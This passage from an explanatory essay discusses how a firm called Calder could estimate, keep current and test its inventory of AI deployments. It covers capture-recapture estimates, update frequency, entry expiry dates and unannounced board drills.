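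Sampling the inventory cannot reveal unlisted deployments, but a second, independent search can give a rough estimate of their number. When Calder's lists covered 32 deployments, an auditor who had not seen them might have visited several departments and found 20 deployments, 16 of which were on the lists. The lists would then have contained 80% of what the auditor found, and perhaps about 80% of all deployments, which suggests a total of 32 / 0.8 = 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if unlisted deployments are also harder for an auditor to find, as employees' private use of chatbots would be.

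Entries also go out of date. If each one changes at random about once every three months, and owners update them once a quarter, about 37% will be wrong on an average day. Monthly updates would cut this to about 15%. Software can keep entries more current when it can read the facts from a system's settings, such as permissions, but not when only a supplier or an owner knows them. The Basel Committee sees promise in using AI and automation to combine risk data, but says that banks are still at an early stage and that the results depend on good source data.

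GFMA argues that approving agents before release is not enough because what they can do may change afterwards, so firms also need to monitor them while they run. Calder could also give every entry an expiry date, like the one on a Profile. An owner in a hurry could renew an entry without reading it, but the board would at least see which entries nobody had renewed.

The most serious objection is that a complete form could make a board feel safer than it should. UBS's managers also received regular reports. Labelling the source of each figure and including a line for missing estimates both help, but they rely on people recognizing the gaps in their own knowledge. An unannounced drill relies on this less, because Calder can check the answer. Suppose the first count in a drill had found only 21 deployments of Halden's model, and a slower count a week later had found 24. The next board report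 should then include the fact that the quick count missed one deployment in eight, and identify which field was wrong in the three missed entries.

Passing every drill would show only that a company can find its deployments quickly. Nobody yet knows whether companies that keep good records have fewer accidents. One of the open research questions Hsu and colleagues list is which parts of a Profile best predict real incidents. Companies could help answer it by keeping old versions of their entries, so that after an accident somebody can check what the record said the day before.
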